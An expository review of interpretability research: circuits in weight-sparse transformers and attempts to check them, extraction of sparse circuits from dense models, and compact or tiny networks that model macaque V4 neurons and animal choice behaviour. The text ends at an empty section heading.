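A language model of this kind splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. At every position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each place in the list is a channel. Each layer in turn reads from the channels and adds its results back. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time, while attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. In a dense model, every unit can read from and write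 to every channel.

Gao and colleagues trained their models in the usual way, but after each step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense networks and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. A zeroed weight can return because the procedure still computes its gradient and keeps the weight if the next update makes it one of the largest. The researchers also set three quarters of the activations to zero in most places in the network.

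The researchers left one part of the model dense, a table of scores for which token tends to follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but anyone can see what each entry means. Without the table, the sparse weights would have had to store the same facts.

### Circuits for twenty coding tasks

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, and in another it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between them.

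The program learns an on-off switch for every node by minimising a combination of task error and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training text. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The model could still do a task when they switched off everything outside the circuit for it, but did much worse when they switched off only the circuit, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task.

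The factor of 16 applies to the number of edges, and a circuit can have fewer edges without having fewer nodes, as in Zhang's pruned vision transformers. A replication that counted nodes, described below, suggests that sparse training usually reduces the number of nodes too.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow by hand. It starts with two neurons in the earliest MLP layer. One, a quote detector, is positive on any opening quotation mark. The other, a quote-type classifier, is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

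An attention head in a later layer then carries the type to the end of the string. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can look at. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

weight of position j = exp(query × keyⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(query × keyᵢ)

In this circuit the key comes from the quote detector, the value from the quote-type classifier, and the query is nearly constant. Suppose query times key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 50 other positions. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the opening mark gets 2,981/3,031 of the attention weight, or about 98 per cent. If the value is +1 at a double opening mark, −1 at a single one, and 0 at all other positions, the head's output is +0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

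This circuit comes close to decomposability in Lipton's sense, since a programmer can say what each part means. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

The other two circuits were harder to understand. The one that tracks a variable's type has 100 connections to the rest of the network, and the one that counts brackets has 283, or about 1,500 including some parts left out of the explanation. The researchers chose all three circuits because they looked simple, but each still took a researcher about a day to work through. Some nodes also served other functions on other text.

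### A failure that the circuit predicted

The bracket circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. In a text of 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a cut-off of 0.075 would separate them. In a text longer than 26 tokens, two open brackets give less than 0.075, so the model would probably close a nested list with only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would probably cause the opposite mistake by making a flat list look nested.

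The real numbers differ from these, but Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. The complete model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the size of a circuit, because the researchers used their understanding of the circuit to predict model behavior they had not looked for when extracting the circuit. It also shows that a small sparse model can sometimes reveal a weakness in dense ones.

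### Circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories, this time measuring circuit size in nodes. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. The difference was clear in two tasks about pronouns. In a third task, about question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

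Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task for which no circuit should exist. The task was to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, in sentences where "he" or "she" belongs. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. This was larger than the circuit of about ten nodes needed for the real pronoun task, but still very small.

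Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the correct rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, which means they followed the wrong rule.

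A reader who works on similar methods suggested in reply how this can happen. A program that is free to switch off any of thousands of nodes can pick nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The small circuit then gives the right answers for reasons that have little to do with the full model.

Drori's circuits may have been more exposed to this problem than the OpenAI team's. Drori set the excluded nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The bracket circuit is better supported than most because predictions based on it held for the unpruned model, but the factor of 16 is an average over tasks, most of which had no such check.

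### More weights in total, fewer per unit

Gao and colleagues varied the total number of weights and the number of non-zero weights separately. When they reduced the non-zero weights and kept the total fixed, circuits became smaller but predictions got worse. When they widened the network, which increased the total, and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, circuits became smaller and predictions improved. "Fewer weights" therefore has to mean fewer non-zero weights if the aim is smaller circuits.

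The arithmetic of a single square matrix shows why this is possible. Each network below has a million non-zero weights between two layers of equal width.

| Units in each layer | Total weights | Share that is non-zero | Average connections into a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | all | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 16 million | 1 in 16 | 250 |
| 32,000 | 1,024 million | 1 in 1,024 | 31 |

To find out what a unit does in the widest network, a reader has to trace 31 connections instead of 1,000. The extra units also reduce the pressure towards superposition. This result matches what Dubova and colleagues expected of large sparse models.

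Predictions can improve because a wider network allows more ways to place the same million connections. The wide network can also compute anything the narrow one can, since its extra units can be left unused. The positions of the non-zero weights also carry information. Recording them takes no bits in the first row of the table, but in the last row, where there are a billion possible connections, it takes about 11 bits per connection, in addition to the bits for its strength. The three networks therefore differ in size by the measure Barceló and colleagues used, which is the number of bits needed to write a network down.

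The network in the first row has the fewest parameters if we count every entry, zeros included, but on this evidence it is the hardest of the three to interpret and performs the worst. The claim that networks with fewer parameters are easier to interpret fits these results better if we count only non-zero weights, and better still if we count connections per unit.

Whether having fewer non-zero weights helps depends on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the nodes of a circuit could work as simple switches, with one value for "on" and one for "off", which are easier to explain than nodes whose exact value matters. The results were noisy, but wider networks with the same number of non-zero weights tended to do better on this test as well, while networks with the same total number of weights but fewer non-zero ones tended to do worse.

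Wider networks also have more units to examine. Understanding the whole network in any row of the table, and not just its circuit for one task, would still require reading a million connections.

### What sparse training costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as a dense model of similar ability. Modern chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and these circuits do the same work even when zeros are scattered through a block. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on these circuits and about 60 trillion on its others. Training also takes extra computation because the method computes gradients for the zero weights, and many neurons end up doing nothing.

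Better software could recover some of this, but Gao and colleagues expect that networks with scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones, and therefore that nobody will train a leading model this way. As of November 2025, they had also not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

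The researchers hope to build a series of readable models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones. The tasks they have studied so far are choices that a beginner in Python could make. They accept that circuits for complex behaviour may be enormous, or that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

### Describing one weight at a time

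A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe what individual weights do across all the text a model was trained to handle. Yosinski demanded something close to this for AlexNet's 60 million parameters.

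The researchers set one weight in an MLP layer to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that predicts whether the weight should matter at a given token. One description checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

To score a description, they measured the model's average loss in four conditions. L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L_off is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere. L_in is the loss when the weight works only where the description applies, and L_out is the loss when it works only everywhere else. Then

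recovery = 1 − (L_in − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. A description that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

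With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit one text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested each chosen description on text not used to choose it. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The strictest test, in the last column, requires a weight's average score over ten new samples to be high enough and reliably better than chance.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
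|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models. This range matches none of the columns, and the paper does not explain it. The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which appears to be another version of the work, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These are the figures for one new sample. The last column is the best guide because it depends least on which text the researchers sampled.

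Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text, while the other two differ in both. The models' ranking is more informative than the absolute rates, because changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking.

Even in the best case, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights had no description that passed the strictest test. Many of these weights have so little effect that random variation in the measurements hides it. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 had a description that passed.

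Other weights may have a clear role that the descriptions could not express. Most of the functions used a single token, and even the longer ones rarely used more than two or three. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description limited to the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. When descriptions could also use the eight previous tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. A function of this kind cannot easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Many of the remaining weights may also have no simple role, and the study's results cannot show how many belong in each group.

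A passing description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. It can still add detail to what we learn from the neuron. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model seems simply to respond to numbers, but which of its nine input weights matter depends on whether the number has one, two or three digits.

The sparse model is easier for a reader to understand mostly because so many of its weights are zero. Of every 100,000 possible connections in Drori's dense model, 1,500 would have a reliable description and 98,500 would not. The sparse model has only about 2,000 non-zero weights per 100,000 possible connections, of which some 190 would have a reliable description and 1,810 would not. The dense model therefore has more weights with a reliable description, but also more than 50 times as many without one.

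### Getting circuits out of dense models

Most models that people want to understand are already dense, so several groups have tried to extract sparse circuits from them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to a finished dense model. At each layer, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back. The training favors predictions close to the dense model's when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

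To test a bridge, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single mark, then used the bridge to translate that change and apply it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of predicting a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two examples, both with hand-picked nodes, show that some channels in the sparse model correspond to something in the dense one. They don't show that the two models use the same circuits.

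Training a second model can be avoided altogether. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparser ones,

W ≈ AB

This puts a row of new units between the original inputs and outputs. A connects each new unit to some of the inputs, and B connects it to some of the outputs. The method fits A and B so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of real activations.

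Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in the language model GPT-2 Small this way and needed fewer edges than two rival methods to reproduce the model's behaviour on four tasks. Splitting the matrix exactly into two dense factors did not give this advantage, so it came from the zeros. In a larger test, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices and then adjusted the non-zero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained to be sparse from the start (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), with the same number of non-zero weights and less than 1 per cent of the training text. Its circuits did about as well as that model's on two tasks and better on the other two.

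We can learn little about the sparsest OpenAI models from that comparison, however, because only about 68 per cent of the weights were zero, not 99.9 per cent, and Yan and colleagues trained the comparison model without the limit on activations. The new units also have many connections. The first matrix that Yan and colleagues replaced has about 2.4 million weights. If half of the weights remain and there are about 770 new units, as in another of their examples, each unit has about 1,500 connections. They also tried the method on a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

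Other methods may avoid the need for sparse weights. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits directly through the MLP neurons of ordinary dense models. They report that a computation can be described with about as few of these neurons as features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split activations into many rarely active parts. This suggests that a dense model may use few neurons for a given task, but each of those neurons still has all its connections, and following them one by one is no easier.

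Circuits from dense models also need the kind of check Drori applied to sparse ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular method that replaces a model's MLP layers with more readable substitutes. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, the method could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The substitute gave the right outputs but would have misled a reader about the order of the computation.

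## Small networks as models of brain and behaviour

People studied the language models and image networks described so far to understand the networks themselves. A neuroscientist who builds a network to predict what a brain area does wants to understand the brain area, but a network with millions of weights may only replace one system nobody understands with another. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says in WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* that we are "very impoverished" in our understanding of AI systems, "much like our own brain".

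Two groups have made small networks and tried to learn from them. Cowley, Stan and colleagues built small models of single nerve cells in macaques (*Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, 2026). Ji-An, Benna and Mattar predicted the choices of animals and people with networks that often have only one to four units (*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, 2025).

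Cowley's group mainly studied V4, an area about midway along the visual pathway whose neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colours. In the retina and V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a single filter followed by a simple nonlinear function predicts neurons' responses well, and researchers can inspect the filter directly, but such models fail for V4. Researchers have had more success there with large networks trained to recognise objects. They fit a weighted sum of the activations in a middle layer to each neuron's responses. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4 via compressed convolutional neural networks*, had already objected that such models involve hundreds of filters, and proposed compressed networks instead. Cowley's group took compression much further. Most of the detailed figures for V4 come from *Compact deep neural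 network models of visual cortex*, a 2023 preprint of the same work by Cowley, Stan and colleagues.

### Choosing the next images

Each of three monkeys had a grid of 96 electrodes in V4. The monkey kept its eyes on a central dot while images appeared for a tenth of a second each, and the researchers counted the spikes (electrical pulses) each neuron fired in response. Some of these "neurons" were probably small groups of cells whose signals the electrodes could not separate. A typical session covered about 50 neurons and 2,000 images, and 44 sessions produced training data for about 78,000 different images.

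They chose only some of these images at random. Their model averaged the predictions of an ensemble of 25 networks, each started from different random weights. Before some sessions, they trained the ensemble on all the earlier recordings, ran it on 500,000 photographs and picked the ones on which its members disagreed most. If half the members predict 10 spikes a second for an image and the other half predict 50, a recording will show which half was closer. If all the members predict 30, the recording will probably teach the researchers less. The researchers also showed "gaudy" images, made by setting every colour value in a photograph to its minimum or maximum. Training on these two kinds of image gave better predictions for ordinary photographs than training on the same number of randomly chosen photographs.

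All 25 members took their input from a middle layer of ResNet-50, whose weights the researchers kept fixed. The whole model had 60 million parameters, and its median explained variance was 0.60. Explained variance is the share of the variation in a neuron's responses to new images that the model predicts, corrected for how much the neuron's responses to the same image vary. The best of the object-recognition networks, ResNet-50 with a simple weighted sum, reached 0.45.

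Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, an announcement of the published article, reports an improvement of more than 30 per cent over competing models, while the preprint reports about 50 per cent. The two figures may be consistent, since 0.60 is 33 per cent higher than 0.45 and 50 per cent higher than 0.40, the rough average for object-recognition networks.

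### Why a large model came first

The next step was to find a small model for each neuron. Training a small network directly on the recordings failed. The network, which had five layers of 100 filters each, reached an explained variance of only 0.11, slightly less than a ResNet-50 with random weights. From its stated dimensions, it had about 136,000 weights, but there were at most a couple of thousand images per neuron to fit them to, so it learned the noise in the recordings along with the pattern.

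Cowley and colleagues therefore used distillation, training the small network on the responses that the ensemble predicted for 12 million photographs. This solved the shortage of data. Showing a monkey that many images just once each, at the experiment's rate of five a second, would take four weeks without a break.

Cowley's group then pruned whole filters, choosing them by how much their activity varied over 5,000 photographs. Abbasi-Asl and Yu had instead chosen which AlexNet filters to prune by how much accuracy fell when each was removed. Cowley's group worked from the last layer back to the first, removing the filters that varied least as long as the others preserved 90 per cent of the variation in the layer's output, and retrained what was left. They chose not to prune single weights because filters with scattered zeros would have been harder to read. They had also smoothed the filters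 repeatedly during training to make them easier to interpret, so the models' readability is not due to size alone.

| Model | Parameters, compared with a compact model | Median explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with random weights | 500 times as many | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects | 500 times as many | 0.45 |
| Ensemble | 5,000 times as many | 0.60 |
| Small network trained on the recordings | about 11 times as many | 0.11 |
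| Compact model, distilled and pruned | 1 (about 12,000 parameters) | 0.55 |

The median compact model has 164 filters, few enough to show in one diagram, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble. The ensemble and the compact models nearly always predicted the same neurons well (the correlation was 0.96), so compression did not worsen predictions for one kind of neuron in particular, whereas pruning AlexNet reduced accuracy on some classes of image. The number of filters depends on the order of pruning, and 164 is not a minimum. When the researchers pruned from the first layer to the last, the median was 264.

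The factor of 5,000 (about 1,000 in the laboratory's announcement) compares a model of one neuron with an ensemble that predicts many. The researchers made compact models for 219 neurons, which together have about 36,000 filters and 2.6 million parameters, only about 23 times fewer parameters than the ensemble. The full reduction therefore helps only someone who wants to understand a single neuron rather than the whole area.

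A small network can evidently hold what the ensemble learned about a neuron, even though the recordings were not enough to train the small network directly. The scientists still had to build, train and run the 60-million-parameter ensemble, and the small network learned only from the ensemble's predictions. Where the ensemble was wrong about a neuron, the small network probably is too.

### Tests on real neurons

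Cowley and colleagues recorded again from two of the monkeys to test the compact models' predictions for images that nobody had tried. They could not be sure of finding the same neurons, because the electrodes may shift between sessions, so they matched each newly recorded neuron to the compact model that best predicted its responses to other images.

First, the researchers searched 500,000 photographs for the ones that should excite each model most. These drove the real neurons to about 2.4 times their average response, compared with about 2.5 times for images that a program had synthesised to excite the models. In a subtler test, the researchers changed the pixel values of photographs by an average of about 4 per cent of their range, which left the photographs looking much the same. Changes meant to raise the neurons' response raised it by 84 per cent, and changes meant to lower it reduced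 it by 33 per cent. A photograph can be altered this slightly in countless ways, so it is impressive that the researchers could use the models to find changes that pushed the neurons in either direction.

The models were poor at predicting how strong the responses would be. They predicted that the synthesised images would evoke over 100 more spikes a second than the best photographs, but the neurons responded about equally to both. The explained variance for the synthesised images was −26, which means that the squared errors were 27 times as large as they would have been from guessing the average response every time. These images were far outside the range the models had learned from.

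The researchers also checked heat maps against the neuron's own responses, which is impossible for an ordinary image classifier. They blurred one small patch of a photograph at a time and recorded how each blur changed the neuron's response. The changes largely matched the compact model's heat map for the same photograph.

These tests all concern which images excite a neuron, and the large ensemble could presumably have passed them too. The advantage of a small model is that researchers can examine its internal workings.

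### Shared filters and a narrow step

Cowley and colleagues found that the compact models typically have about 50 filters in each of the early layers but only five to ten in each of the last two. The drop comes between the third and fourth layers in almost all models, and the researchers call it the consolidation step. The early filters are similar across models, while the later ones differ. The researchers concluded that V4 neurons share a set of simple features and differ in how they combine them.

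To test this, they trained a single network for all 219 neurons, which shared the same filters in the first three layers. With ten filters per shared layer, the network predicted responses better than ResNet-50 did, and the improvement began to level off at about 50. Predictions were worse when the shared filters were left at their random starting values, so it mattered which filters the neurons shared. Going by its stated dimensions, the 50-filter version has about 30,000 weights in its layers and 884 more for each neuron, or about 220,000 in total. That is about 270 times fewer than the ensemble has, which is a fairer comparison than the factor of 5,000.

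The consolidation step may be an artefact of the models' design, since each compact model has a single output and so has to narrow somewhere. Pruning in the opposite order gave the same pattern, which rules out pruning order as the cause. But all the models had the same five-layer design, and the narrowing might have come elsewhere with more or fewer layers. The researchers regard consolidation as a hallmark of V4, although the evidence for this comes only from models.

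In the published article, Cowley and colleagues extend the work beyond V4 and report that models of V1 and of the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later visual area, can also be compressed strongly. They see this as a general principle of the visual cortex. The IT result is more surprising, since researchers could already describe many V1 neurons with a single filter. Others continue to study V1 and V4 with models built on large networks, as in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*.

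*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation* reports that networks with as few as four convolutional layers predict mouse neural responses as well as much deeper ones. "Small" here refers to the number of layers rather than the number of weights. AlexNet, which did best among several well-known designs compared in the study, has only eight layers but about 60 million weights.

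### How one model detects a dot

Cowley and colleagues give their most detailed explanation for a model that responds most strongly to three or four small dots. They chose it because the images that drew its strongest responses were full of dots. When they then varied the size of a single dot in an otherwise plain image, the model responded strongly to small dots but weakly to tiny or large ones.

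They expected to find filters shaped like dots, but there were none. So they removed one filter at a time and measured how much the response to different dot sizes changed:

index = Σ(r′ − r)² / Σr²

Here r is the intact model's response to a dot of a given size, minus its average over all sizes, and r′ is the same quantity after the removal. If the removal changes nothing, the index is 0. If the model then responds equally to all dot sizes, every r′ is zero and the index is 1. (A removal that doubled every r would also score 1, so one also has to look at the response curve.) Removing one filter in the fourth layer gave an index of about 1 and a flat curve. Almost all of the earlier filters scored below 0.5, so the selectivity must come from several of them acting together.

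The researchers next removed filters from the third layer cumulatively, always taking the one that mattered least. They could remove about 40 of the 54 without much effect. Of the last 12, six turned out to do something simple:

1. The first two layers turn the image into maps of edges and other simple features.
2. Four filters in the third layer each respond to one of the curved corners of a dot, and shift their activity inward.
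3. Two others respond to long edges, and their output counts against a dot.
4. The network adds up the six maps position by position, and a ReLU sets negative totals to zero.
5. A filter in the fourth layer and the final readout turn what is left into a predicted response.

A made-up example shows why this favours small dots. Suppose each corner filter contributes 1 at a single position. With a small dot, all four contributions land on the same position and add up to 4. A small dot has no long edges, so the edge filters subtract only 0.2, leaving 3.8. With a large dot, the corners are too far apart for the contributions to overlap, so four positions get 1 each. The edge filters subtract 1 at each position, leaving nothing. Without the subtraction, the four separate 1s would also add up to 4, so overlap alone would not favour small dots. A tiny dot excites the corner filters too weakly to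 matter.

Each of the six filters has a role that can be described in a sentence, but together these roles explain only how the model responds to the size of an artificial dot. Most of the other filters in the third layer probably help process real photographs, for example by filtering out background textures. A reader therefore understands one behaviour of this compact model, which has roughly 12,000 parameters, rather than the whole model.

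The researchers confirmed that some real V4 neurons act like dot detectors, but not that these neurons combine corners and long edges as the model does. A small network can compute one function in several ways, as the two versions of the six-weight network did, so a model may match a neuron's responses and still work differently. The compact models also leave out known features of the visual cortex, such as feedback connections. Cowley's group suggests tracing the connections between neurons and switching some of them on or off, which could show whether dot-selective neurons receive these inputs.

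### Reading a network with one unit

Ji-An and colleagues modelled a simpler system, or at least simpler data. In one of their six tasks, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options, A₁ and A₂. One gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and at some point these probabilities swap without warning.

Psychologists usually describe behaviour in such tasks with short formulas. In reinforcement learning models, the animal keeps a running value for each option and raises or lowers it after each outcome. In Bayesian models, it keeps an estimate of the probability that A₁ is currently the better option. Ji-An and colleagues instead trained recurrent networks to predict the next choice from the previous choice and its outcome. In the more complicated tasks, the network also received the state that the choice had led to. The network retains information from earlier trials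 only in the activations of its units, so a network with one unit retains a single number.

Such a network can be drawn completely on one sheet of paper. The horizontal axis shows the animal's current preference according to the network, expressed as

L = log(probability of A₁ / probability of A₂)

L is 0 if both options are equally likely to be chosen. It is 2 if the chance of choosing A₁ is about 88 per cent, and −2 if it is about 12 per cent. The vertical axis shows the change in L after a trial. Each of the four curves shows one kind of trial, defined by which option was chosen and whether it gave a reward. Where a curve lies above zero, the trial moves the preference towards A₁, and where it crosses zero, the preference does not change.

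It helps to draw a classical model first. In a reinforcement learning model with a single variable, the change after choosing A₁ is

α(M − L) with a reward, and −αL without one,

where α is the learning rate and M is the strongest preference that rewards can produce. Both are straight lines with slope −α. If α is 0.3 and M is 3, a reward for A₁ raises L by 1.5 when the animal strongly preferred A₂ (L = −2), but only by 0.3 when it already preferred A₁ (L = 2). Repeated rewards bring L to 3 and repeated failures bring it to 0, where the animal is indifferent.

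In a Bayesian model, by contrast, a failure of A₁ has the same effect as a reward for A₂, so those two curves coincide, and no outcome leads to indifference. The model's belief also changes little after a surprising reward if it was nearly certain beforehand.

The plot for one monkey resembled reinforcement learning more than Bayesian inference. Failures pushed the preference towards indifference, and surprising rewards changed it a lot. But the lines were curved, which means the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was. The curves for the two kinds of failure separated when the preference was strong, so the monkey's tendency to repeat a choice also depended on its preference. Finally, repeated rewards led to a stronger preference for A₁ than for A₂. None of the classical models the researchers compared had these properties.

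### A reward that leads to indifference

Another discovery came from a two-stage task, in which a rat's choice leads to one of two states before any reward. Choosing A₁ leads to state S₁ 80 per cent of the time and to S₂ otherwise, while choosing A₂ reverses these probabilities. One state gives a reward more often than the other.

Suppose the rat chooses A₁, lands in S₂ by chance and gets a reward. A rat that repeats whatever worked should now favour A₁, whereas one that understands the task should favour A₂, which usually leads to S₂. To see what the rats did, Ji-An and colleagues computed where the network's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. For rewards that followed such rare transitions, the preference settled near indifference between A₁ and A₂.

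They found this "reward-induced indifference" in several rats and mice. It was weaker in a harder version of the task, in which the links between choices and states also changed occasionally. Animals that showed more of it tended to do better at the task (correlation 0.62).

With two units, the researchers can plot the network's state as a point on a plane and use arrows to show how each kind of trial moves it. For a monkey in the first task, the two units corresponded roughly to the values of the two options. When a choice failed, its value moved towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in the usual models of forgetting. For example, if the chosen option had a value of 0.8 and the other 0.4, moving a quarter of the way would lower the chosen option's value to 0.7. The researchers added this rule to a reinforcement learning model, which then predicted choices better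 than the versions with ordinary forgetting and almost as well as the two-unit network. They had used the network to find a formula that is shorter and easier to remember than the network itself.

### Few units but more parameters

In these experiments, a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. One reason is that the one-unit networks for the animal data have a separate set of weights for every combination of choice, state and reward. Ji-An and colleagues call their networks tiny because few quantities in them change from trial to trial. They distinguish the number of these quantities from the number of fixed parameters that determine how the quantities change.

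The extra parameters seem to have made the discoveries possible. The classical model, with two parameters, α and M, can only fit straight lines, so nobody could have noticed from fitting it that the monkey's learning rate varied. The one-unit network could fit a curve, and it was still interpretable because the curve depended on only one variable.

More parameters also make overfitting more likely. To guard against it, the researchers fitted the networks on some trials, chose their settings on others and measured accuracy on a third set. Each network was more accurate than every classical model with the same number of variables, though in some cases the advantage was modest. Two units were enough for the monkeys in the first task, and four were best for 17 mice in the hardest of the animal tasks. The researchers also simulated animals that followed a known formula, and the networks predicted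 their choices as well as the formula did.

However, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the classical models, and human volunteers usually complete fewer than 200. As in the V4 study, the solution was to train a large model first. A big "teacher" network learned from all the subjects at once, and a small "student" network for each subject then learned to reproduce the teacher's choice probabilities. These probabilities contain more information than the choices, since a choice of A₁ looks the same whether its probability was 55 or 95 per cent. For one typical mouse, a student network needed 350 trials to beat the best classical model, while a network trained without a teacher needed about 3,000.

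The large model was therefore not always necessary. The monkeys, rats and mice had each completed thousands of trials, and small networks trained directly on those trials worked well. Cowley's group had about 2,000 images per session and a far more complicated input. Whether a scientist can start with a small network seems to depend on how much data they have per parameter.

### Limiting information instead of units

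Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), made recurrent networks readable by restricting the flow of information, without making the networks tiny. Their networks have five variables, each updated by a separate small network. The stated layer sizes imply a total of roughly 600 weights and biases, about ten times as many as in Ji-An and colleagues' smallest networks.

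Every variable, and every input to the networks that update it, passes through a "bottleneck", which multiplies the value by a trained number m and adds random noise with variance s². Each use of a bottleneck costs

½(s² + m²x² − 1 − ln s²)

where x is the value that goes in. If m is 0 and s² is 1, the bottleneck puts out pure noise, carries no information and costs nothing. If s² is 0.01, it lets values through almost unchanged and costs at least 1.8. Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the total cost, so a channel stays open only if it improves the predictions enough. Afterwards, a reader can ignore the closed channels and see from the open ones which variables affect which.

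To check the method, Miller and colleagues generated choices from two artificial learners with known rules. One learner has a value for each of two options, and each value depends only on its own option's outcomes. The other has one variable that tracks rewards regardless of the choice and influences how a second variable changes. In both cases the network ended up with two open variables and the right connections. This is a stronger test of interpretation than accuracy alone because the network could be compared with the true mechanism.

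They then fitted data from 20 rats. Earlier research had produced a model of these data with three parts: a fast tendency to seek rewards, a slower habit of repeating choices, and a very slow "gambler's fallacy" component. When β was low enough, the disentangled networks predicted choices about as well as that model or slightly better, and about as well as a standard recurrent network.

But the explanation depended on β. For one rat, a β of 0.03 gave a network with one variable, which mixed reward-seeking with habit. A β of 0.01 gave two variables, and 0.003 gave three. In the three-variable network, the slowest variable changed how the other two learned, whereas in the human-made model it only affects the choice. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several networks at several values of β and inspecting them all, which would give a scientist several readable accounts of the same rat.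 Cross-validated accuracy could help choose between them, but the researchers accept that a simpler network may sometimes be more useful even if it fits less well.

They also admit that the recovered model is not guaranteed to be the one the brain uses, and they say the method generates hypotheses automatically but does not test them. Ji-An and colleagues mention disentangled networks as an option for behaviour too complex for their own design. Comparing the two approaches on the same data would be the natural next step, as Miller and colleagues proposed in 2023.

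### What new experiments confirmed

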